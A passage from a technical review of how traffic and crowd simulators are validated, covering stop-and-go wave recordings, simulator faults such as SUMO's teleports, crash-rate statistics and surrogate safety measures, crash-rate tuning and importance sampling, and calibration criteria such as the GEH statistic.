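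Some of the disagreement comes from how the data were processed. Kerner denies that severe bottlenecks, such as accidents, cause uniform jams without waves. Waves in such dense traffic follow one another so quickly that the smoothing in earlier studies could have erased them. To settle the disagreement, Treiber and colleagues propose fitting the competing models to one set of measurements, testing them on another, and favouring the model with fewer parameters if the results are similar. Checking the onset, hysteresis and waves is enough to validate a simulator, whatever the theory behind its model.

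### Recordings of whole jams

Detectors cannot show which driver caused a wave, so researchers also need the paths of individual vehicles. NGSIM was the main source of this data for many years, but Ji and colleagues list it as covering just 45 minutes on 640 m of road. A wave at 16 km/h crosses that distance in under two and a half minutes, whereas Treiber and Kesting say waves develop over 5 to 10 km. Han and colleagues add that NGSIM contains mostly traffic that was already congested, while a study of the capacity drop also needs the free traffic before and beyond the jam.

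NGSIM's vehicle paths also contain tracking errors, which grow much larger when researchers calculate accelerations from the positions. The data give each vehicle's position ten times per second. If one position is 10 cm too far forward, the calculated speed is 1 m/s too high in one step and 1 m/s too low in the next. That looks like braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of free fall. A model fitted to such data may learn braking that no driver did, while heavy smoothing removes real braking along with the errors.

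Tracking noise of the same size on every car would hide the small fluctuations at the front of a line more than the large ones at the back, making the fluctuations appear to grow slowly at first and faster later. NGSIM's results show the opposite pattern, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain them.

I-24 MOTION, the system near Nashville, has 276 cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles (6.75 km) of motorway. The recordings that Ji and colleagues used cover 47 hours. Multiplying road length by recording time gives a total about 660 times that of NGSIM. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths from morning traffic between May and July 2024.

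With this much data, Ji and colleagues could follow waves from beginning to end. The slow regions split and merged several times on average, which had rarely been visible before. Wave speeds were steady, but less so in the outer lanes, perhaps because of the ramps. The front and the tail of a wave travelled at different speeds. A simulation in which all waves are parallel stripes that never meet would therefore be too regular compared with these recordings.

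I-24 MOTION's data also contain errors. In *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2025) found paths in which vehicles overlapped, drove off the road or moved in impossible ways, and many paths that broke off. The cameras shift when their poles expand in the sun or lean in the wind, and the tracking program can confuse one vehicle with another. When two vehicles came within a car's length of each other, the team deleted one of them. If the deleted car was real, the driver behind it seems to keep an unusually large gap. Broken paths do less harm to a space-time diagram, because the speed in each cell is calculated only from the distance and time that each fragment covers within it.

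### Learned models on I-24

Jayawardana and colleagues cut 40 hours of these recordings into nine-second scenes and used them to train SMART, the model from the Waymo challenge. SMART selects each movement from a list of 512. In normal training, the recorded movement counts as the only right answer, even if it comes from a tracking error. The team also tried label smoothing, which spreads 10% of the target probability evenly over the whole list, so a single wrong label has less influence. They scored eight-second rollouts with the Waymo challenge's method, on recordings they had cleaned more carefully.

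| Model | Overall realism | Speed and acceleration | Staying on the road | Smallest average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.689 | 0.758 | 0.543 | 4.22 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.700 | 0.759 | 0.537 | 4.06 m |
| SMART | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.718 | 2.01 m |
| SMART with label smoothing | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.773 | 1.34 m |

Label smoothing improved results on every measure, but the test measures almost nothing about jams. A program in which every car keeps its speed can't start or dissolve a jam, yet it scored only 0.011 less than the Intelligent Driver Model overall and beat both versions of SMART on speed and acceleration. SMART leads overall largely because its cars follow the lanes. Jayawardana and colleagues introduce their work with the need to simulate "phantom traffic jams", so the obvious next step would be to run the model for an hour and draw the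 space-time diagram.

Richardson, Hasan and colleagues (2025) name the space-time diagram as their target in *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA*. They built one mile of a Nashville motorway in CARLA, a three-dimensional simulator for testing self-driving cars, and placed a test car on the road. CARLA controls the test car and all vehicles within 150 m of it. In a 50 m strip beyond each end of this zone, vehicles follow recordings of real traffic and pass their speed on to the simulated traffic.

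The published test consists of two 30-second runs, which the team compared with the recordings by eye. In light traffic, the test car's path was consistent with the recorded ones. In the other run, a stop-and-go wave moved along the carpool lane. The recorded cars there almost stopped, but the test car only slowed down. CARLA had let vehicles switch from the carpool lane to emptier lanes, which weakened the wave. The test car also started from a standstill because of a technical fault.

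Even a perfect result would show only that simulated drivers can pass on a wave, not that they would create one, because the wave enters the simulation from the recordings. A wave at 16 km/h moves only about 130 m in 30 seconds. Richardson and colleagues plan to replace CARLA's drivers with ones based on the Intelligent Driver Model and to improve lane changing.

### Jams that the software shortens

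A realistic driver model won't produce realistic jams if the rest of the program handles queues wrongly. SUMO has a faster "mesoscopic" mode for large networks, which tracks every vehicle but calculates only the time at which it may pass from one section of road to the next. Ni, Akopian and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting mesoscopic traffic flow simulation in SUMO*, found that this mode systematically underestimates congestion.

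When a car leaves the front of a full road section, the cars behind it move up one after another, so space opens at the back only after the last one has moved. In one of the tests, a 110 m section holds about 15 cars and each takes about a second to move up, so the next car should wait about 15 seconds to enter. The fault is that the mesoscopic mode applies this delay only when both this section and the one behind it count as jammed. If the section behind is still free, the next car can enter after 1.27 seconds, and the queue spreads backwards too slowly.

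Ni and colleagues tested this on a street with six such sections and traffic lights, where a side street fed extra cars into the fourth section. Over three simulated hours in the fast mode, the three sections before the bottleneck became congested later than in SUMO's normal mode, cleared earlier and held fewer vehicles while congested. An alternative that tracks the empty spaces at all times agreed closely with the normal mode. The test compares one simulation with another, so it shows that the fast mode is a poor substitute for the normal mode, which could have faults of its own. Ni and colleagues report that SUMO's developers are working on a replacement for the fast mode.

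The normal mode interferes with severe jams. If vehicles block each other completely, SUMO can "teleport" one that has been stuck too long, taking it out of the queue and putting it back further along its route. *Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) compared roundabouts with traffic lights in a simulated network of 16 junctions. Traffic locked up in an irregular version of the network with heavy, fluctuating demand and roundabouts at every junction. SUMO teleported about 1,350 vehicles per four-hour run, compared with 263 when the junctions had traffic lights that respond to arriving cars.

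At the stated demand, about 20,600 vehicles should have travelled in each run. With traffic lights, 17,307 completed their trips. With roundabouts, only 7,444 did, and there was one teleport for every five or six completed trips. Each teleport frees road space without a vehicle driving out of it, so the roundabout network probably looks better in these figures than it would under the same rules without teleports.

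Dailisan and colleagues treat the teleports as a further sign of gridlock, but their finding that the roundabouts fail under this load doesn't depend on the teleports. The exact load at which the roundabouts fail is less certain, because simulated drivers could not reroute around the blockage and in effect used only one lane of each roundabout, which probably lowered its capacity.

Average delays can also make gridlock look milder than it is, because the study's mean vehicle delay includes only vehicles that reach their destination. In the worst conditions for the roundabouts, between 29% and 65% of vehicles did. Anyone comparing a simulated jam with a real one should therefore check how many vehicles the program teleported and how many never arrived.

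## Rare conflicts and collisions

A busy bottleneck can jam every weekday, so modellers have plenty of real jams to compare with their simulations. Crashes are much rarer. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers in Michigan had about 3 crashes per million miles between 2016 and 2021, or about one every 540,000 km.

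Conflicts and collisions are too rare to change an average much. Suppose drivers in one simulator crash once every 500,000 km, and drivers in another crash ten times as often. At 40 km/h, 500,000 km takes 450 million steps of a tenth of a second. If each crash disturbs the driver's speed for five seconds, the nine extra crashes affect 450 of those steps, or one in a million, so the two simulators' histograms of speed and distance would look identical.

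Recordings also contain few crashes. The 44,500 test clips of the Waymo challenge together follow the Waymo car for about 99 hours. At 40 km/h it would cover roughly 4,000 km, a distance over which an average Michigan driver would average 0.007 crashes. A model trained on such clips has almost no real crashes to learn from, and labelling errors add far more false ones.

### How much driving it takes

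If crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test of $n$ kilometres without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about $3/n$ per kilometre. It therefore takes about three million crash-free kilometres to show that a driver crashes less than once per million kilometres.

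Estimating the rate takes much longer. A count of $N$ independent events has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N$, so the 95% margin of error is $1.96/\sqrt N$ as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%,

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt N}=0.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\approx 96$$

If an event happens once per million kilometres, observing 96 of them takes about 96 million kilometres of driving. The largest study of everyday driving, SHRP 2, put recorders in the cars of over 3,500 Americans and recorded 55.5 million kilometres (34.5 million miles) of driving (*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024)). At the same rate, that distance would give about 56 cases and a margin of error of 26%. If those cases were split evenly among five types of crash, each type would have about 11 cases and a margin of error of nearly 60%.

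A simulator can cover such distances, but a count of zero accidents may be uninformative. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), a car drove 400 m through SUMO's traffic five million times without an accident. The arithmetic above would put the rate below 1.5 accidents per million kilometres, since the car covered two million kilometres in total. But SUMO's drivers follow rules meant to prevent accidents, so driving further would not have made the test more informative. The same car had 276 accidents over the same distance in traffic modelled on recorded driving.

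### Near misses as a substitute

Crashes are so rare that collecting enough data on one junction can take years, and a junction that hasn't been built has no crash data. Since the late 1960s, researchers have therefore counted traffic conflicts, in which two road users will probably collide unless one brakes or swerves. They expect places with more conflicts to have more crashes.

A common sign of a conflict is a low time-to-collision. At junctions, where vehicles approach from the side, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a two-dimensional version:

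$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the velocities of the two vehicles, and $d_{ij}$ is the shortest distance between their outlines, measured along the direction of their relative velocity.

Another measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a turning car clears the crossing point at 10.0 s and an oncoming car reaches it at 11.2 s, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s.

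Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time identify different events. Two cars that cross at constant speed and narrowly miss each other have a very short post-encroachment time, but their time-to-collision is infinite throughout because they were never on course to collide. A driver who brakes to a halt just in time has a very low time-to-collision, but may then wait so long that the post-encroachment time suggests no danger. A simulator should therefore match real traffic on both measures.

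### How well simulated conflicts predict crashes

The best-known test of simulated conflicts comes from the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008). The model, SSAM, is a program that reads vehicle paths from a traffic simulator and lists conflicts with a time-to-collision of up to 1.5 s. The researchers simulated the morning peak at 83 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia and compared the conflicts with crashes in insurance records.

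The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary of the project, reports mixed results. Simulated conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a formula that used only average daily traffic accounted for 68%. The correlation between the junctions' rankings by conflicts and by crashes was 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this modest agreement may reflect traffic volume, because busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes.

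The comparison may have favored the formula, which used traffic for the whole day, while the SSAM simulations covered only the morning peak. Simulation would be most useful for new kinds of layout, where a formula fitted to existing junctions is little help, but the comparison didn't test this because all 83 junctions were of one familiar kind.

The simulated drivers seem to have been much too good at judging gaps in traffic. In the Federal Highway Administration's totals, 94.2% of conflicts were rear-end, 5.6% involved a lane change, and only 0.2% involved crossing paths, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Crossing conflicts were also the only type that did not correlate significantly with crashes.

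The choice of simulator mattered even more. For one junction in one morning peak, the program found 85 conflicts with VISSIM, 271 with AIMSUN, 427 with Paramics and 2,178 with TEXAS. The researchers had used VISSIM to estimate about 20,000 conflicts per crash. An engineer who applied this ratio to the TEXAS output would predict 26 times as many crashes as one who applied it to the VISSIM output.

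Even within VISSIM, the number of conflicts varied considerably with the settings, according to *Field validation for surrogate safety assessment methodology (SSAM) using a multi-purpose micro-simulation* (2006), a thesis at the University of British Columbia. Some simulated vehicles also changed lanes abruptly for no apparent reason. In all four simulators, vehicles sometimes drove through each other. SSAM was good at finding such faults, and the developers of TEXAS and VISSIM revised their programs as a result. This made it useful for verification even where its safety predictions were weak. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues add in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* that the predictions were probably weak because developers built these simulators to study traffic flow and left out some behaviour that matters for safety.

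### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A fixed ratio treats all conflicts alike, although a time-to-collision of 0.3 s is much closer to a crash than one of 1.4 s. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, accounts for this difference. Hydrologists use it to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of measurements.

One version divides the observations into blocks, such as hours, and takes the lowest time-to-collision in each. Reversing the sign makes the most dangerous value the largest, so 1.5 s becomes −1.5 and a crash is any value of zero or more. If each block contains many encounters, the largest values $z$ often follow a Gumbel distribution, with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$:

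$$\Pr(Z\le z)=\exp\!\left[-e^{-(z-\mu)/\beta}\right],\qquad \Pr(\text{crash})=1-\exp\!\left[-e^{\mu/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose the location is −1.5 s and the scale is 0.2 s. The chance of a crash in a one-hour block is then about $e^{-7.5}$, or 0.00055. With a scale of 0.25 s, the exponent is −6 and the chance is 0.0025. If every hour of the year were alike, the first scale would give about 5 crashes a year and the second about 22.

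The two junctions look almost the same in a typical hour, when their lowest times-to-collision are 1.43 s and 1.41 s. The difference becomes clear only in the worst hour out of a hundred, when the lowest values are 0.58 s and 0.35 s. With 40 hours of video, the 95% margin for the scale is still nearly 25%, which is too wide to tell the junctions apart with confidence.

The other common version uses every conflict beyond a threshold $u$ instead of one per block. With scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, the chance that such a conflict is a crash is

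$$R=\left(1-\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $u$ is negative, for example −1.5 for conflicts under 1.5 s. If $\xi$ is below zero, the distribution has an end point. With $\sigma$ = 0.4 and $\xi$ = −0.4, no conflict can get more than one second past the threshold, so time-to-collision never falls below 0.5 s and the predicted number of crashes is zero. Simulated drivers who always brake in time could easily produce data like this.

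Liu, Prato and Markkula applied the threshold version to five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times with SUMO and five times with a learned model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Crash predictions based on the learned model's conflicts were in line with police records. SUMO's conflicts produced no meaningful predictions, and the researchers suspect this is because they had not adjusted its driving rules to these junctions. They had not adjusted the learned model to Leeds either, which makes its result more impressive.

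The result is promising, but a prediction can easily agree with so few crashes. If a junction had six crashes in the three years of records, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4 a year. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses, but crashes in which a driver never looks up may follow a different distribution from near misses in which the driver looks up in time.

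The crashes that the learned model generated were a poor guide to real ones. Liu, Prato and Markkula had predicted this, because even the largest driving datasets contain hardly any crashes. A simulator can therefore produce realistic near misses but unrealistic collisions.

### Setting the crash rate

If a model cannot learn crashes from recordings, its developers can adjust it until its simulated drivers crash as often as real ones do. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, did this with NeuralNDE, a simulator of a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They had roadside sensor recordings, as well as police reports of the crashes there from 2016 to 2020.

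A neural network trained on the recordings predicts where each vehicle will be 0.4 s later. On its own, it produces far too many crashes, so another part of the program checks whether any vehicles would overlap. If so, it lets the crash happen with a certain probability, and otherwise moves the vehicles apart.

Yan and colleagues found this probability by trial and error. If a probability $p$ gave a crash rate $c$, and the real rate was $c^*$, they tried $p\,c^*/c$ next. They then set a separate probability for each type of crash $j$:

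$$p_j=p\,\frac{r_j}{s_j}$$

where $r_j$ is the type's share of real crashes and $s_j$ its share of simulated ones. Suppose that accepting 1% of crashes gives twice the real rate. The next value to try is 0.5%. If rear-end crashes then make up 40% of simulated crashes but only 20% of real ones, their probability drops to 0.25%.

The final simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Both rates are about 65 times the Michigan average because the distance includes only driving in one of the state's most crash-prone roundabouts. The match in crash rates, like the match in crash types, shows only that the adjustment worked.

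The other comparisons are better evidence. Yan and colleagues report good agreement on crash severity, how close vehicles came in near misses, and post-encroachment times, and nobody adjusted the acceptance probabilities to fit any of these. NeuralNDE also matched real speeds and the gaps at which drivers gave way much more closely than SUMO did. However, the network had learned from traffic at the same roundabout, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. And because the program turns most predicted crashes into near misses at the last moment, the closest near misses probably depend partly on its rule for pushing vehicles apart.

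### Giving drivers human errors

When a crash is about to happen, NeuralNDE either allows or prevents it. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later simulator from the same group, starts with possible causes of crashes. It calls these "adversities" and defines a trigger, a behaviour and a probability for each. For example, a driver who comes within 20 m of a vehicle travelling at least 5 m/s slower has a small probability of behaving in a way that leads to a rear-end collision. Other adversities include pedestrians who run across on red and cyclists who swerve.

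In the current version, every driver has a small chance at each step of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). This one kind of lapse can cause dangerous lane changes, failures to give way and red-light violations. Otherwise the drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule, which cannot produce realistic crashes by themselves (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

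The Michigan team adjusts the probabilities of the various errors until the rate and types of crash match official statistics. In a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, the crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with the state's 3.00. Liu and colleagues say this confirms the simulator's fidelity, but this is again a figure they had tuned the simulator to match. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

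The simulator also has a way round the need for millions of kilometres, known as importance sampling. It makes dangerous behaviour much more common near the car under test and gives each resulting crash less weight:

$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is everything the surrounding drivers do in test run $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal simulated traffic, $q$ is its probability in the dangerous version, and $I$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if not. If a reckless lane change happens once in 100,000 opportunities in normal traffic and once in 100 in the dangerous version, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

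Sun and colleagues say the method makes estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would cut 96 million kilometres to between 960 and 96,000. An earlier motorway test, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found speed-ups of several orders of magnitude without loss of accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the normal version of the same simulator, so if the simulated drivers don't make the same kinds of mistake as real ones, the faster estimate from importance sampling will also be wrong.

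Using TeraSim, Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, crashes 4,160 times per million miles. They put this at about 2,000 times the human rate, which they give as 1.86 crashes per million miles. They probably mixed up their units, since the Michigan rate is 3.00 per million miles, or 1.86 per million kilometres. Autoware's crash rate would then be about 1,400 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues later put it at about 1,000 times.

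One of these crashes exposed a problem with Autoware that could not have appeared in a simulator whose drivers always stop in time. A simulated driver cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a standstill. When the road ahead was clear, it set off very slowly, and the driver behind failed to react and hit it. The driver behind was at fault, but Autoware might have avoided the collision by driving less cautiously.

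### Pedestrians and crowds

Simulated pedestrians have the same problem with collisions. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error to cross roads in the driving simulator CARLA. Its human-like limits include imprecise eyesight, one decision every 0.3 s, and a delay of about 0.35 s before it moves. Like people, it hesitates more in dense traffic, accepts shorter gaps after a long wait, and sometimes turns back halfway.

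Vehicles hit Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts to cross a road. They hit CARLA's standard pedestrian 23.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 7.5% is above the real rate. The real rate is far lower, because someone who crossed four roads a day at that risk would be hit about twice a week.

This is partly because the researchers had switched off yielding to pedestrians during training, but the rewards probably explain more. The pedestrian gains 40 points for getting across and loses 120 for being hit, so crossing is worthwhile whenever the risk of being hit is below 25%, even before counting the penalty for waiting. Real pedestrians would not accept a risk anywhere near that high. All ten behaviours that the researchers checked changed in the right direction with traffic conditions, but those checks would not have exposed this problem.

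Rare events in crowds often involve no collision, such as when someone suddenly turns back against the stream. If one passenger in a thousand does this, a station with 50,000 passengers a day has 50 such turns. They hardly affect average speed, but each forces other people to dodge. A modeller could compare the number of turns per kilometre walked in recordings of real crowds and in the simulation, after excluding tracking errors that look like turns.

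Average density can hide dangerous crowding. Suppose a hall of 1,000 m² holds 1,000 people, 80 of whom are packed into 10 m² by a door. The average density is one person per square metre, but the density by the door is eight. A safety test should therefore record the highest local density and how long it lasts. Extreme value theory could in principle extrapolate from daily peaks to rarer, higher densities, but this is risky for crowds. Once bodies press together, people can no longer choose their own movements, so measurements from looser crowds may be little help in predicting a crush.

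### Should simulated agents crash?

Researchers disagree about how to treat collisions. Some hold that a realistic simulation must include human error at its true rate. Yan and colleagues argue that if simulated drivers keep more distance than real ones, a self-driving car tested among them will seem safer than it is. By the same reasoning, traffic that crashes too often would make the car seem less safe than it is, or train it to be too cautious.

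The other side treats collisions as faults to remove and count separately. Cornelisse holds this position, and *Apollo World* takes a similar approach. Many of the collisions it removes come from replayed traffic. Replacing that traffic with agents that react raised the share of ordinary scenes without a collision from 92.32% to 98.94%, without removing any human error.

A simulation's collision rate can depend heavily on how aggressive its agents are set to be. In one set of busy scenes, other vehicles collided with the test car in 3.8% of cases with the standard settings, 2.1% with the most cautious agents and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Because someone can get a particular rate by choosing the setting, reaching that rate doesn't show that the collisions are realistic.

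Even self-play drivers, which almost never crash by benchmark standards, appear to crash far more often than real drivers. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the collision rate was 0.2% when agents trained with a little human data controlled all the traffic, and their trips lasted 6.4 seconds on average. At 10 m/s that is 64 m, so if 0.2% is the share of agents that collide, each has a collision about every 32 km. The Michigan figure is one every 540,000 km. Benchmarks count light touches that nobody would report to the police, and their scenes are busier than average, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 17,000.

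Even very careful simulated drivers still collide much more often than people, and the Leeds study suggests that a learned model's collisions don't resemble human ones. Both sides therefore have good reason to remove these collisions, though they still disagree about whether developers should then put human errors back in.

Simulated drivers should make mistakes when the simulation is used to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash on public roads, since some of its crashes will begin with someone else's mistake. These mistakes need realistic causes as well as a realistic frequency, because a self-driving car can prepare for a driver who drifts across the lane but not for one who jumps sideways.

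Realistic near misses may be enough to compare two junction designs, in which case simulated crashes can be left out of the calculation. A planner estimating everyday queues can simulate drivers who never crash, and block lanes by hand to see the effect of an accident. Someone training a self-driving car wants the car to avoid collisions, whatever the traffic around it does.

Stress tests need crashes, but the crash rate doesn't have to match that of real traffic, as long as nobody quotes the simulated crashes per kilometre as an estimate of risk. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which deliberately generates crashes. Its developers compare them with real ones by where the vehicles hit each other and how the drivers' behaviour unfolds, from the first intention through awareness of the danger to emergency braking.

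## Tuning a model and passing standard tests

The Michigan researchers calibrated a simulator by adjusting it until its drivers crashed at the real rate. Engineers calibrate almost every simulator before they use it, and often present its fit to the calibration data as evidence of realism. A good fit to data that wasn't used in calibration is much stronger evidence.

### Calibration as a search

Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, describe calibration as a search for the parameter values with the smallest error:

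$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta} f\left(\mathcal{O},\tilde{\mathcal{O}}_{\theta}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is one set of parameter values, such as the drivers' time headway and the number of cars entering at each ramp. $\Theta$ contains all the sets the engineer is willing to try. $\mathcal{O}$ stands for the measurements, $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}_\theta$ for the same quantities in the simulation, and $f$ for the difference between them. A person or a program tries one set after another and keeps the best, $\theta^*$.

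The search also fits whatever was peculiar to the day of the measurements. Suppose the average travel time along a road varies independently from day to day with variance $\sigma^2$, and an engineer tunes a model to match one day's time exactly. The model's squared error on other days then averages $2\sigma^2$, because the measured day and the new day both vary. A model set to the true long-run average would have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. Tuning to the average of $k$ days gives $\sigma^2(1+1/k)$, so more days help, but the engineer can find out the error on new days only by measuring some.

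In *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models*, Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues (2013) call it circular to validate a model only on the data used to develop it.

Errors in two parameters can also offset each other. If a simulated road has too little congestion, an engineer can let in more cars or change how drivers follow each other, and either change may produce the right queue. Hickert and colleagues expect these offsetting errors to matter more in larger and longer simulations.

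Tuning can also make quite different models fit the data about equally well. In 2004, Brockfeld and colleagues fitted ten car-following models to recordings from a Japanese test track, and no model was clearly the best.

### The GEH statistic and US road criteria

Road engineers often judge a calibrated model by its GEH statistic, which compares a simulated hourly flow $M$ with a counted one $C$:

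$$\mathrm{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

With 1,100 simulated and 1,000 counted vehicles per hour, the GEH is $\sqrt{20{,}000/2{,}100}\approx3.1$, which is within the usual limit of 5. That limit allows smaller percentage errors on busier roads. A simulation can exceed a count of 100 by 56%, a count of 1,000 by 16% or a count of 5,000 by 7% and still pass.

The GEH depends on the length of the count. If the same traffic is spread evenly over the hour, each quarter-hour has 275 simulated vehicles and 250 counted ones, and the GEH drops to 1.5. Applying the limit of 5 to quarter-hour counts without converting them to hourly rates therefore makes the test much weaker.

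An hourly count can also miss a jam. Suppose a stalled lorry stops the real traffic for ten minutes, but all the waiting vehicles get past the counter before the hour ends. The count is still 1,000, and a simulation with a steady flow of 1,100 and no jam passes with a GEH of 3.1. Comparing the hourly rates for those ten minutes alone, 1,100 and zero, gives a GEH of 47.

The 2004 edition of the US federal guidance on traffic simulation gave, as an example of a target, a GEH below 5 in more than 85% of cases. The current edition, which Noblis wrote in 2019, derives its limits from how much real traffic varies. The engineer groups days with similar conditions, picks one representative day, and compares the simulation with it interval by interval. There are four criteria:

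- About 95% of the simulated values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the representative day.
- Two-thirds lie within one standard deviation.
- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days in the group.
- The average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, is at most a third of that difference.

If travel times on similar days differ from the representative day by two minutes on average, the simulation's average error must be no more than two minutes, and it must be no more than 40 seconds too slow or too fast overall. With short intervals, these criteria can reveal the ten-minute jam that the hourly count hid. But where jams are unpredictable, the days differ so much that the limits become wide, and a simulation without any jam might still pass. The criteria are also used to judge the calibration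 itself, so a model that meets them still needs to be tested on other data.

### Hidden work in automatic calibration

Manual tuning is slow. Hickert and colleagues cite an estimate that collecting data, building a motorway model and calibrating it takes 180 to 4,500 working hours. Researchers have therefore developed programs that search for parameters automatically.

Hickert and colleagues call this automation largely an illusion, because people still do much of the work by hand and rarely document it. They choose the range for each parameter, decide which parameters to leave out, and use local knowledge to set up the initial traffic. They also choose the simulator's time step and its warm-up time, during which vehicles fill the empty road. When a method does well, readers can't tell how much the program contributed.

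Comparisons between published methods are scarce too. In their review, Hickert and colleagues found only one paper that compared a new method with more than one earlier method. Even researchers who use a method of the same name usually write their own version of it.

Their benchmark, AutoTune, gives every method the same roads and data in SUMO. The small network is a 1.3 km road with an on-ramp. The medium one is three miles of the I-24 motorway near Nashville in one direction, and the large one covers four miles in both directions. The benchmark includes five methods:

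- **SUMO defaults:** only the traffic demand is fitted to the detector counts.
- **Bayesian calibration:** recorded vehicle paths determine a range of plausible parameters for the Intelligent Driver Model, and the method allows for a driver's errors being similar from one moment to the next.
- **Genetic algorithm:** the program combines and randomly changes the best sets of parameters over many generations.
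- **SPSA:** the program changes all parameters slightly at random, checks whether the error falls, and moves in the better direction.
- **Simulation in the loop:** a global search adjusts car-following and lane-changing parameters to data from roadside detectors.

The table shows the average errors on the small network, where the "real" traffic was itself an eight-minute simulation with 400 vehicles. The headway error measures how far the simulated distribution of headways is from the true one.

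| Method | Error in vehicle counts | Error in headways | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO defaults | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| Bayesian calibration | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation in the loop | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

SPSA and simulation in the loop matched the counts about equally well, since the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. But SPSA's error in speeds was more than three times as large, because it had searched for parameters that matched the counts without also requiring the speeds to match. An engineer who checked only the counts would have had no reason to prefer either method.

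Hickert and colleagues conclude that methods do better when they tune more kinds of parameters, as SPSA and the genetic algorithm do. The table only partly supports this, because simulation in the loop tunes fewer kinds but had the lowest errors in headways and speeds.

The working paper gives numerical scores only for the small network, but it includes speed diagrams for the large one. On the large network, the genetic algorithm reproduced a day of constant congestion reasonably well but failed on a day with stop-and-go waves. None of the methods reproduced such waves adequately at this scale, and in the worst cases the waves disappeared. Hickert and colleagues note that earlier publications had implied better performance.

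Hickert and colleagues did not run the same method with and without an expert's adjustments, so their results don't establish whether the lack of manual adjustments is to blame. They left a comparison with manual calibration for later because of the hours it takes. The size of the illusion is therefore still unknown.

Researchers usually leave some parameters out of the calibration, but changing one of these by 10% could more than double the error in the simulated speeds. In one example, a 10% change in the time step alone visibly altered the stop-and-go waves. Two researchers could therefore use the same published method on the same road and reach opposite conclusions about it.

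Measurement errors also make calibration harder. On the small network, where the true traffic was known exactly, adding 5% random noise to the detector data made the calibrated simulation clearly worse. Errors in recorded vehicle paths can distort a calibration in the same way.

### Official tests for evacuation software

Official guidelines for crowd models prescribe small test scenarios. The best-known list, written by the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for passenger ships, had 11 tests in its 2007 version. RiMEA, a German-language project, adapted this list, and its version has been used with 14 scenarios. Ronchi and colleagues reviewed the IMO tests for the US standards institute NIST and proposed 17 tests for buildings (Technical Note 1822). The international standard ISO 20414, *Fire safety engineering* (2020), sets out a protocol for verifying and validating building evacuation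 models, mainly agent-based ones.

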